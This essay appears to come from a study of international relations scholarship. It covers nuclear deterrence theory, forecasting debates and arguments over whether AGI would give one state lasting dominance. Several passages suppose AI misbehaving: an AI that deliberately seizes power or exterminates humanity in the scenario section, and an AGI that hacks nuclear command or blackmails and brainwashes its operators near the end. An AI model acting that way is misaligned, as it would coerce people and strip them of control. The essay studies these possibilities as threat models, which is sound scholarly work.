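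Bernard Brodie, a professor at Yale, was one of the founders of nuclear strategy. He and his colleagues had a draft of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) ready by February 1946, six months after Hiroshima. Brodie set out eight postulates about the bomb and deduced its effect on war from them. Two of the postulates were that one to ten bombs could destroy any city in the world, and that no adequate defence existed or was likely to.

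Brodie supported these postulates with figures from the war that had just ended. The Hiroshima bomb had destroyed about four square miles. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer estimated that the Nagasaki bomb could have destroyed ten, so Brodie reckoned that ten well-placed bombs would knock out New York. His case against defence relied on Britain's record against the German V-1 flying bomb. On 28 August 1944, the best day of the defence of London, the British shot down 97 of 101 approaching V-1s. If the four that got through had carried atomic bombs, that record would not have saved the city.

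In *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), the next essay in the same book, Brodie considered how states would act. Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. If the attacker did, even victory would not be worth the damage, and retaliation did not have to be certain to deter it. Brodie concluded that the military had so far existed to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

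Later theorists expressed this kind of reasoning in terms of expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results. In a simplified version, *G* is what an attacker gains if its victim does not retaliate, *L* is what it loses if the victim does, and *r* is the probability of retaliation. If peace is worth zero to the attacker, then attacking does not pay when

(1 − *r*) × *G* < *r* × *L*, or equivalently *r* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

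If an attacker would lose twice as much from retaliation as it hopes to gain, the probability of retaliation must exceed 33 percent to deter the attack, but just over 1 percent is enough if it would lose a hundred times as much.

The formula does not explain why a country whose cities already lay in ruins would retaliate, since that would not restore them. The economist Thomas Schelling addressed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that a state can commit itself beforehand in a way that makes backing down difficult, or take steps that raise the risk of a war neither side wants. The second threat is easier to believe than a threat of deliberate suicide because the state does not fully control the danger. Frank Zagare, who did not accept this as a full solution, argues in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that the classical theory has to treat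 states as rational when others deter them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

Achen and Snidal observe that Schelling's work also contains no intensive case studies, although it is full of examples "from across the millennia." These ideas spread between 1955 and 1965, which Walt (1991) calls the Golden Age of security studies.

### The 1989 dispute over deterrence theory

Later, from the 1970s, George, Smoke, Lebow and others tested the deductive theory of deterrence against detailed studies of past crises. They concluded that deterrence often failed in ways the theory did not explain. Achen and Snidal defended the theory in a symposium on the question that *World Politics* published in January 1989.

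They argued that case studies are essential for building theories but cannot test them, and that the critics had chosen their cases badly. A crisis occurs only after somebody issues a challenge. When deterrence works well, nobody issues one, so a collection of crises leaves out many of deterrence's successes. King, Keohane and Verba later used this as an example of selection bias.

Achen and Snidal also admitted that game theorists were still struggling to produce a fully satisfactory version of the theory. They thought its main conclusions were foreseeable anyway, just as people could believe Newton's laws before physicists fully understood gravitation.

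George and Smoke (1989) quoted this admission in their reply, *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*. They mainly objected that Achen and Snidal had given no way to measure the theory's terms in a real crisis, so the theory could not predict how any particular case would turn out. They added that deterrence can fail for several reasons, that a challenger usually has more than one way to press its demands, and that defenders can offer rewards as well as make threats.

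Fearon (2002) later argued that both sides had overlooked how states select themselves into crises. Suppose ten states would like to seize a territory whose defender is obviously willing to fight for it. Nine give up. The tenth wants the territory so badly that it goes ahead, and further threats do not stop it. The historical record contains one crisis and one failure of deterrence, although the defender's resolve deterred nine of the ten states. Fearon showed that threats made during a crisis therefore tend to fail in the cases where they are most credible. The same problem can arise whenever the people who influence an outcome also decide whether the case occurs.

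The symposium shows that a leading journal would publish a defence of deductive theory, even an incomplete one. But by 1989 the theory's defenders and critics had decades of evidence to argue about, which AGI theorists do not have.

### What nuclear theorists had

The most important difference is that the bomb existed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, Brodie was working on naval strategy on the day of Hiroshima and switched to nuclear weapons within days. So even the best-known theorist of a war that never happened started only after the weapon had destroyed two cities. Someone writing about superintelligence in 2014 was like a strategist writing about atomic bombs before 1945, but in a worse position in one respect, because AI researchers had no consensus that AGI was possible, while Brodie and colleagues report that scientists agreed the bomb was possible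 long before it existed.

Nuclear theorists also had government patrons. A surviving copy of the February 1946 draft is marked "Property of General D. D. Eisenhower" and bears a date in March. Eisenhower was then the US Army's chief of staff. The US Air Force soon paid for research at the RAND Corporation, where Brodie, Schelling and other strategists worked. Writers on superintelligence had no comparable government support in the 2010s.

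Nuclear strategists had readers like these, so they depended less on academic journals. Brodie's *The Absolute Weapon* came from a Yale research institute, and Albert Wohlstetter's warning that American bombers were vulnerable to a surprise attack appeared in Foreign Affairs in 1959. International Security (founded in 1976) and Security Studies (1991) did not yet exist, and King, Keohane and Verba had not yet written their textbook. The precedent therefore shows that a subject without cases could become central to IR, but not that Brodie's volume would get past today's reviewers.

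Scholars of nuclear strategy later studied the crises over Berlin, Quemoy and Cuba, but Brodie wrote before all of them. If the field could begin without crises to study, the lack of AGI crises is a weak reason to keep the subject out of international relations journals.

Brodie's success is also a single case, chosen because he turned out to be mostly right. *Brodie at the Beginning*, a 2014 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, says that some of his predictions were wrong but that nobody foresaw the nuclear future better. Others who reasoned in a similar way were mistaken. In 1921 the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that bombing cities would quickly break a nation's will to fight, but Britain and Germany both endured years of bombing in the Second World War. Oppenheimer and Brodie drew different conclusions about the same weapon because they made different assumptions about retaliation.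 A reviewer in 1946 would have had no past nuclear crisis to help decide between them.

Defenders of the AGI arguments can reply that testing a claim only on past cases assumes that the future will resemble the past. In *The Politics and Science of Prevision*, Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty describe a mismatch between social scientists, who study the past and present, and policymakers, who have to act on the future. They also cite the historian Reinhart Koselleck's view that in modern times change became too fast and too deep for people to rely mainly on experience.

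Brodie had the same argument with the US Navy. In October 1945 Admiral Chester Nimitz said that people had been able to devise a defence against every weapon so far. Brodie answered that "history is at best an imperfect guide to the future" and that Nimitz had the history wrong, since body armour still offered only marginal protection after five centuries of firearms. Brodie also expected a break with the past because the new explosive was several million times as powerful, pound for pound, as any before it.

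That figure came from a weapon that physicists had built and tested. The equivalent figure for the dominance claim is how fast a lead grows once AI does most of the research. For years, the claim's proponents could only assume a value, but researchers can begin to measure it as developers automate more of their own work.

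## Distrust of forecasting after the end of the Cold War

Every argument about AGI is partly a claim about the future, and IR scholars have reason to distrust such claims because almost no one in their field foresaw the end of the Cold War. They have since debated why they missed it and whether their field can predict anything. There is much less evidence that this failure led editors and reviewers to reject forecasts.

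### The argument over 1989

Between 1989 and 1991, communist rule collapsed across Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union broke up. The historian John Lewis Gaddis made the best-known complaint about IR's failure to foresee this, in International Security's winter 1992/93 issue. He examined behavioural, structural and evolutionary theories of world politics and found that none had prepared its users for these events. He thought scientific methods had produced no better forecasts than traditional ones. Kitchen's guide to the debate in *Understanding the End of the Cold War* (2010) adds that Gaddis blamed theorists for seeking deterministic laws while natural scientists were coming to accept unpredictability.

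If Gaddis was right, reviewers should distrust any forecast based on IR theory. Other scholars gave different explanations for the field's failure to predict the end of the Cold War, with different implications for arguments about AGI.

Ted Hopf, who replied to Gaddis in the same journal, blamed the sociology of the discipline more than its theories. According to Kitchen, Hopf thought this sociology had kept scholars from asking the right questions. Scholars cannot predict an event with a theory they never apply to it, and this could happen with AGI if they avoid the subject because their colleagues do not consider it serious.

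Cox (2009), in *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, blamed Western experts on the Soviet Union. Most of their many theories about the Soviet system led them to expect it to survive its problems. IR scholars similarly depend on AI researchers for the technological premises of the AGI arguments, and better IR theory will not help if those researchers are wrong.

James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett defended scientific prediction in 1996. They distinguished a prediction, a claim about what will follow under certain conditions, from a prophecy, a claim about what will happen regardless. Naming the exact day and hour a third world war will start would be a prophecy. Their main example of a useful prediction came from democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies rarely fight one another. The theory implied that tensions would ease if the Soviet Union became more democratic, and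 some people had noticed this implication before the Cold War ended.

But someone still had to foresee that the Soviet Union would become more democratic. AGI arguments have the same difficulty. "If one state automates AI research first, it will dominate" is a prediction in Ray and Russett's sense. Reviewers can assess its political logic, but the prediction does not establish whether any state will automate AI research.

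A few scholars came close to predicting the end of the Cold War. Kitchen names the sociologist Randall Collins, who had a theory of how geography and overextension weaken large states. According to *Comparing Political Futures*, an article on forecasting in political research, Collins thought predictions about large political changes should allow a margin of decades. By that standard, a forecaster could reasonably say that AGI will arrive "within decades", but not name a year.

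### The case for scenarios

In "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems" (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2000), Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber argued that IR scholars should stop imitating physics. *Academic Forecasting Practices in International Relations*, a 2018 study in Russian by Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues, summarizes their reasons.

Bernstein and his co-authors thought that world politics resembled the balls on a billiard table after a break. Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be on a given date, but nobody can do this for the balls, although they obey the same laws, because a tiny change in the shot changes the whole result. Physicists can use probabilities for radioactive decay because they are describing trillions of atoms, but a scholar of war has few cases and can get more only by grouping together events that have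 little in common.

Unlike atoms, people also learn, and they react to past events, their own expectations, and what researchers tell them. For example, a government that believed a forecast that its rival would build AGI might sabotage the rival's project, which would make the forecast wrong.

In a later chapter, *Social Science as Case-Based Diagnostics*, the same four scholars (Bernstein, Lebow and colleagues, 2007) wrote that five decades of well-funded theorizing had produced very little that anyone could rely on. They called even the strongest generalizations, such as that neighbouring states are more likely to fight, "close to trivial".

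They recommended scenarios instead. The researcher separates what is already fairly certain from what is not, combines the two in several stories about how events might unfold, and looks for early signs of which story is coming true. In a scenario exercise on AGI, existing nuclear arsenals would be fairly certain, while the speed at which AI takes over AI research would be uncertain. AI might take over the research slowly in one story and quickly in another. A growing gap between the leading AI developers would be an early sign of the fast one.

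At least one of the five leading IR journals has published scenarios of the future. In 1998, Security Studies printed an article by Stein and others with five scenarios for Israeli-Palestinian relations in 2002.

### How often the journals publish predictions

Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues examined whether IR scholars had taken this advice. They searched eight journals, including the five leading ones, for articles from 2006 to 2015 with words such as "forecast", "predict", "scenario" and "likelihood" in the title, abstract or keywords. They included only authors with at least two articles in these journals during the decade. The search found 172 articles, of which 160 remained after they removed false matches. At least two people coded each article separately, and a third settled any disagreements.

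The coders divided the articles into those that made general predictions and those that made concrete ones. A general prediction is about what makes an outcome more likely. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright, for instance, found that economic sanctions make a dictator more likely to fall if the regime depends on one person, but not if a party or the army runs it. A concrete prediction is about particular actors and events. Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind argued that broad sanctions would put little pressure on North Korea's Kim Jong Il, and that a threat to cut off his hard currency and luxury goods would work better.

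| | Concrete predictions | General predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 15 | 145 |
| Used quantitative methods | 8 | 125 |
| Worked within realist theory | 8 | 17 |
| Made policy recommendations | 9 | 35 |
| Gave no time frame | 14 | 144 |

Only about 9 percent of the articles made concrete predictions. None gave a date in 2020 or later, and only four articles (2.5 percent) were about technology. The sample contained nothing comparable to an article predicting AGI in the 2030s.

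These figures probably overstate how much forecasting the journals publish. The search terms included "expect" and "probability", which are common in statistical tests of past data, so many of the 145 general predictions are not forecasts in the everyday sense. The sample also excludes anyone who published only once in these journals, and newcomers may be more willing to write about unusual subjects.

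A larger team, Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues (2021), repeated the exercise with TRIP's database of journal articles in *International studies in an unpredictable world*. The database covers 12 leading journals, and its 2017 release contained 7,792 articles from 1980 to 2014, according to the TRIP Project's *Journal Article Database Codebook* (2020). The team added its own codes to separate generalizations from predictions about concrete situations. It found that a growing number of articles offer predictions, but that the share about concrete situations has stayed small. Even fewer develop a story or specify a period. Most of the concrete predictions come from a niche with its own themes and aims.

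Some of the concrete articles are about events that have never happened. In 2011 International Security published Bruce Bennett and Lind's study of what would follow if the North Korean government collapsed. They estimated that stabilizing the country would take 260,000 to 400,000 ground troops, without predicting when the collapse would come. An article about the consequences of AGI could take the same form, but Bennett and Lind could base their numbers on earlier stabilization missions, and nobody has comparable experience with AGI.

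### How accurate the predictions have been

The end of the Cold War prompted many new predictions. In 1990, for example, John Mearsheimer warned in *International Security* that Europe would become less stable. Christopher Fettweis later checked such predictions against events, in *Evaluating IR's Crystal Balls* (2003) and again in *International Studies Review* in 2004. Neorealists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power among states, had expected other states to form a counterweight to the United States, several great powers to emerge, and conflict to increase. Constructivists, who give more weight to ideas and norms, had disagreed, and Fettweis found that they had been closer to the truth on all three points.

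Fettweis's result depends heavily on when he checked. In 2004 the United States had no equal. China's rise and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fit neorealist forecasts much better. A long-range forecast can look wrong for years before events support it, and nobody can say in advance how long to wait before rejecting it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest test of expert forecasts. For almost 20 years he asked experts from politics, universities, business and journalism to forecast events inside and outside their specialities. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question listed three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed.

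The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC's *The Guessing Game* reports more than 82,000 predictions. Each question had three outcomes, which probably explains the difference, because 28,000 times three is 84,000.

Tetlock scored experts' forecasts on calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said his major finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident. The forecaster Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* that about 15 percent of the events Tetlock's experts considered impossible happened,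 and about 25 percent of those they considered certain did not. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

These results are an equally good reason to discount a scholar's confident date for AGI and a confident statement that AGI will not arrive this century.

IR scholars do make forecasts when pollsters ask them to. Donovan (2019), in *Scholarly (Over)confidence and Global Predictions*, reviews their answers to TRIP polls and finds a mixed record that has not reduced their confidence. Donovan counts a 2015 poll, in which 72 percent thought a violent confrontation in the South China Sea was unlikely, among the successes. But violent confrontations between states are rare, so anyone who always predicts against them will usually be right.

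Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In the Good Judgment Project, which the US intelligence community funded in the early 2010s, he and his colleagues found that some people forecast much better than others and that training helps. Jarrod Hayes, an IR scholar who took part, points out on Duck of Minerva that even these forecasters were accurate only about the near future, and suggests that prediction might largely "go out the window" in IR.

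A 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues partly contradicts this. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, responded that the very near and very distant future are the easiest to predict, as with most people's routine tomorrow or the movement of continents over aeons. Most proposed dates for AGI fall in the difficult range between them.

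### Whether 1989 caused the distrust

There is little sign that the journals published fewer forecasts after 1989, as they should have if the failure to foresee the end of the Cold War had made reviewers averse to them. International Security printed Mearsheimer's predictions the year after the Berlin Wall fell, and Security Studies printed scenarios eight years later. Fomin and colleagues found that the number of predictive articles rose over time and the share of concrete ones held steady. Only a count that started well before 1989 could rule out an earlier drop, and nobody seems to have reported such a count.

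Forecasting was a minority interest in IR even during the Cold War. Nazli Choucri and Thomas Robinson edited a volume on it in 1978, and other scholars tried to predict conflicts in the 1970s and 1980s, but most of the field went on explaining the past. Bernstein and his co-authors trace this to a change that began decades before the Cold War ended, when scholars separated theory from policy to make their work more scientific.

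IR scholars' training explains more of their distrust of forecasting than the failure to predict the Soviet collapse does. Methods textbooks tell authors to test causal claims on cases whose outcomes they know. According to *International Relations as a Social Science* (2005), IR is most useful when scholars identify causes with some confidence, rather than when they offer opinions, "however intelligent and well informed". A reviewer with this view would object to a forecast even if IR had predicted the Soviet collapse. Nygård (2015) reports in *Prediksjon i internasjonal politikk* that IR scholars generally believe their theories can explain but not predict, a belief Nygård considers mistaken.

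The Soviet collapse may have strengthened distrust of forecasting by giving sceptics a memorable example of failed prediction. This is a guess, because no editor or reviewer appears to have said publicly that the collapse led them to reject a forecast.

The episode may also have changed the kind of forecasting scholars prefer. *Comparing Political Futures* describes a sharp increase from about 1990 in social science articles with "scenario" in the title, and lists 74 publications that develop scenarios for particular countries or regions. A writer who offers several futures does not have to choose one, which must have been attractive after 1989. Business also had an influence, since the oil company Shell had popularized scenario planning in the 1970s and 1980s.

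The recent growth of conflict forecasting is further evidence against a general aversion to prediction. Since 2017, researchers at Uppsala University have run a system that forecasts political violence up to three years ahead. Michael Ward, a political scientist at Duke University, called for less theory and more prediction in the Journal of Global Security Studies (quoted by the Dupuy Institute). Kristian Skrede Gleditsch (2022), a former president of the association that owns International Studies Quarterly, lists prediction among his research interests.

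The five leading journals publish less of this work than some others. The 2018 study's search found 172 articles, of which 79 came from the Journal of Conflict Resolution and the Journal of Peace Research together, 19 from International Organization, six from Security Studies and two from World Politics. The first two journals publish a lot of statistical research on war, so the difference probably has more to do with methods than with attitudes to the future.

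### Why a date for AGI is harder to accept than a conflict forecast

A reviewer who accepts a forecast of civil war can consistently reject a forecast of AGI.

| | Forecast of civil war | Date for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Hundreds | None |
| Usual horizon | Months to a few years | Years to decades |
| Chances to check it | Every country, every month | Once |
| Definition of the outcome | A number of battle deaths | Varies by author |

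Past cases supply a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in similar circumstances. If 5 percent of countries with a certain income and recent history have had a civil war within three years, a forecaster can start from 5 percent and adjust. For AGI, the starting point depends on arbitrary choices. One simple rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats each year without success as a failed attempt and assumes that nothing else is known. After *n* failed years, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

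*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

If attempts to build AGI began in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field of AI its name, there had been 70 failed years by 2026, and the chance of AGI within the next ten is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12 percent. If the count starts in 2012, when neural networks began to outperform other methods of image recognition, the chance is 10 ÷ 25, or 40 percent. Neither calculation uses the best evidence there is, which is what AI systems can now do. Using that evidence requires a theory of how current abilities lead to AGI, which is a technical matter outside IR.

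The long horizon of AGI forecasts is a particular obstacle for journals. Someone who forecasts conflict can compare last year's forecasts with what happened and report the result in the manuscript. An author who wrote in 2014 that AGI would arrive by 2040 could not make that comparison. Intermediate forecasts, such as when an AI will first do a week's programming unaided, partly solve this problem because readers can check them sooner.

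Even when the date arrives, a single event is weak evidence of who was the better forecaster. Suppose one person gives AGI by 2040 a 60 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. The result would favour the first forecaster by three to one if AGI arrives by then, and the second by two to one if it doesn't. Either result could easily happen by luck. Conflict forecasters who cover 170 countries get more than 2,000 monthly results a year. These results are not independent, because a war in March usually continues in April, but they are still far better evidence of a forecaster's skill.

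*Comparing Political Futures* also reports that predictions are most successful for single policy decisions over short periods and less reliable for the international system as a whole. It cites the sociologist Daniel Bell, who thought that analysts could predict gradual, largely self-driven changes, such as population trends, more reliably than the choices of political leaders. An AGI forecast involves both, since computing power has grown fairly steadily for decades but a government could decide next year to restrict it.

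Some scholars think probabilities are the wrong tool for a subject like this. They rely on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, they do not know the probabilities and may not know all the outcomes.

Peter Katzenstein, a prominent IR scholar at Cornell University, applies the distinction to AI in a book published in November 2025. In its concluding chapter, *Re-sizing Worlds*, he argues that conventional IR theories treat the world too much like a casino (Katzenstein 2025). He takes AGI seriously as a possibility, and writes that AI could cause catastrophes that threaten human survival or bring a leap in knowledge that helps slow global warming. He writes that "we simply do not know" which to expect.

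In another chapter, *Theories, Models, and Methods*, Katzenstein discusses "p(doom)", Silicon Valley's term for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 percent if the industry remains unregulated. Katzenstein thinks people use such numbers to express fear of the unknown in the familiar language of calculable risk.

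Forecasters can answer that, although they often lack a reliable base rate, some people have still given well-calibrated probabilities in forecasting tournaments. But the tournaments tested short-range questions that resolved before the contest ended, so the results do not show that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction accurately.

Uncertainty does not justify ignoring AGI either, because a reviewer who does not know how likely it is cannot assume that the probability is close to zero. Governments have to decide how much to spend on guarding against it, and spending nothing makes sense only if they consider it very unlikely or think that nothing would help.

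### Fictional scenarios about AI

Scenarios seem to avoid these difficulties because they do not require a probability. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, examines how American officials use fictional scenarios to prepare for AI and other new technologies. Montgomery and Nelson approve of the practice up to a point. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, US agencies did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they considered such a plot highly unlikely. Thinking about what is possible, not only what is probable, can correct that kind of mistake. For instance, a 2001 exercise on a smallpox attack showed that American hospitals could not cope with a sudden rush of patients.

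Montgomery and Nelson worry mainly about psychological biases. Planners tend to fix on one scenario and judge everything else against it. When a story is frightening, people forget to ask how likely it is, and they find a detailed story more convincing even though each added event makes it less probable. The argument that the first state to build AGI will dominate the others has six premises. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26 percent. A vivid account of the same events could easily seem more likely than that.

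They also warn that dramatic scenarios draw attention away from ordinary dangers. In 1960, 90 percent of the RAND Corporation's nuclear war scenarios began with a surprise attack on the United States, an unlikely way for a war to start. Planning for such an attack encouraged the United States to keep its weapons ready for immediate launch, which raised the risk of an accidental war.

One of Montgomery and Nelson's AI examples is the story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and exterminates humanity in a struggle over resources. They call the story extraordinarily implausible, but they do not reject the idea of losing control of AI. They list an AI that deliberately seizes power among the more likely dangers that the story draws attention away from.

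To keep scenarios realistic, they borrow a rule from the study of alternative histories, where a historian changes as little of the past as possible. Under their version, a "minimal rewrite of the future", writers should avoid heroic assumptions about technology, such as the assumption that humanity will soon reach the "singularity", when technological progress becomes explosively fast. They also want scenarios to reflect how real organizations adopt new technology, which is slowly and often badly.

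The rule about organizations is useful for AGI, because many accounts barely discuss the time an army needs to buy, test and learn to use a new system. The rule about technology is harder to defend. Historians can stay close to a real past, but nobody knows which future is normal, so the rule in effect assumes that current trends will continue. In 1939 it would have excluded a bomb that could destroy a city. What counts as a heroic assumption also changes over time. AI taking over much of AI research was a large assumption in 2020, and it is a smaller one now that AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code.

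Advocates of scenarios reply that critics mistake scenarios for forecasts. Naazneen Barma and colleagues made this argument in International Studies Perspectives in 2015. They describe scenarios as plausible stories about how the future could differ from the past, and they use them at an annual conference to help doctoral students find research questions. A scenario used this way can succeed without coming true, as long as it leads a student to an important question that others have overlooked.

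*Comparing Political Futures* is more skeptical of scenarios. It argues that they work well when planners use them to develop policies, but that much academic work merely describes a few standard futures. It quotes an earlier critic who called the method "something of a cop-out", because writers can appear to predict without taking responsibility for a prediction. The choice of scenarios also implies a judgment about likelihood. A writer who includes AGI but not, for example, an alien invasion evidently thinks AGI is likely enough to deserve attention, and a reviewer may fairly ask why.

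Journals would also show little evidence of Barma and colleagues' approach. A student might start with a scenario in which China is about to build AGI, become interested in why states attack rising rivals, and publish an article about preventive war in the twentieth century without needing to mention AI.

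## Testing the claim that AGI gives one state lasting dominance

James Fearon, who studies crisis bargaining and deterrence, is one of the few leading IR theorists to have examined the dominance claim in detail. He did so in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He cites two works as examples of the claim, both by authors from outside IR.

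### The argument for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the first version in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 and that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. He therefore had both inside knowledge and a financial stake. The argument has six steps, and *Summary of Situational Awareness* condenses the first two.

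1. Developers build AGI, perhaps by 2027, and it speeds up AI research.
2. Superintelligence follows about a year later.
3. Its owner runs billions of automated scientists and engineers, who fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.
4. Robots take over factory work, so the owner can also build the new weapons in enormous numbers.
5. A lead of one to three years becomes as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.
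6. The leader can destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival uses them.

The fifth step follows from the third. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the usual pace, so a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner thinks the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War had a lead of about that size over Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition won with guided munitions, better sights and early stealth aircraft, so he concludes that a decisive advantage doesn't require miraculous technology.

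But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is not evidence for the sixth step. For that step, Aschenbrenner relies on technologies that do not exist yet: better sensors to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If AI improves fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might suffice, perhaps through hacking alone. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical difficulties would slow progress.

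The second work is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They distinguish two levels of advantage, and only the second matches the full dominance claim. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue others in most conflicts but still has to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" no longer has to fear retaliation and can decide its rivals' fate.

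Hendrycks and colleagues also give a numerical example of the first step. In it, developers make 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. In principle, that equals a million human researchers, but even if AI research sped up only tenfold overall, ten years of progress would take one year.

### The proposal for mutual sabotage

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States must win the race and use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would not let the United States get that far. China would be at America's mercy if an American project succeeded, and in danger from the AI itself if the Americans lost control of it. Either way, China would have reason to sabotage the project, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one.

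Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, for example by bribing or blackmailing insiders to tamper with an AI's training. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a data centre nearly impossible to protect. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build, which would give rivals time to interfere.

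"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage already deters states from seeking dominance through AI. It holds that this standoff exists by default and that states should preserve it. It advises governments to agree on what each level of sabotage means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals do not attack ordinary AI services by mistake.

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the prediction into three premises and estimates the probability of each.

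- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent).
- If so, it carries out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The numbers are personal estimates, but the breakdown shows where the proposal is vulnerable. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI research speeds up gradually, so a rival may never see a clear moment to act. If AI improves too quickly, China may not notice in time, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. Delaney doubts the first premise mainly because even a superintelligence might fail to overcome nuclear deterrence, which is Fearon's subject.

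### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence survives

Fearon defines AGI broadly enough to include superintelligence, so his argument covers both. He claims that AGI is unlikely to make a state much better at taking large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed rival. He expects it to cause other harms, mainly by helping small groups to make biological weapons and spread distrust. He writes that he has no "considered views" on AI systems that might themselves threaten humans.

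He argues that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten to destroy the enemy's population. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AGI made the United States far richer, a nuclear state losing a war against it could still destroy American cities.

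Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

To undo nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to provide either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment must work together in an operation that nobody can rehearse against the real target. The defender can also add decoys cheaply.

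Even a perfect missile defence would not fully protect a state from nuclear attack, because its rivals could deliver weapons by other means. They could smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities in advance, hide weapons on the seabed or send nuclear torpedoes into its ports. Russia is already developing such a torpedo, the Poseidon, apparently in part because of American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to detect at sea, states could move them to large inland lakes, out of reach of enemy anti-submarine forces.

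Fearon also looks for limits that would apply to any intelligence:

- **Physics.** AGI will not travel faster than light.
- **Randomization.** If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, AGI cannot know the choice before the order goes out.
- **Complexity.** AGI will not be able to say whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe.
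- **Organization.** A brilliant weapon design still needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, so AGI will not find one.

These limits differ in how much they help a state under attack. Randomization prevents prediction, but if a captain chooses a patrol area by tossing a coin, a good enough sensor could still find the submarine there. Forecasting a war years ahead is much harder than locating a few hundred objects today. Organizational problems matter more, since they would slow the conversion of an AI lead into working weapons and give rivals time to respond.

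### "AGI Calvinball"

Fearon uses the name "Calvinball" for debates in which AGI may have any power the laws of physics allow. In the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, Calvinball is a game in which players make up the rules as they go along.

Fearon considers an AGI that could hack a country's nuclear command system. The country could respond by air-gapping the system, which means cutting it off from outside networks, but AGI might be able to brainwash or blackmail the people who operate it. Fearon says he does not know what anyone could do then, and he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems. If AGI gave a rival a perfect missile shield, the country could smuggle bombs past it, unless AGI could also catch every smuggler.

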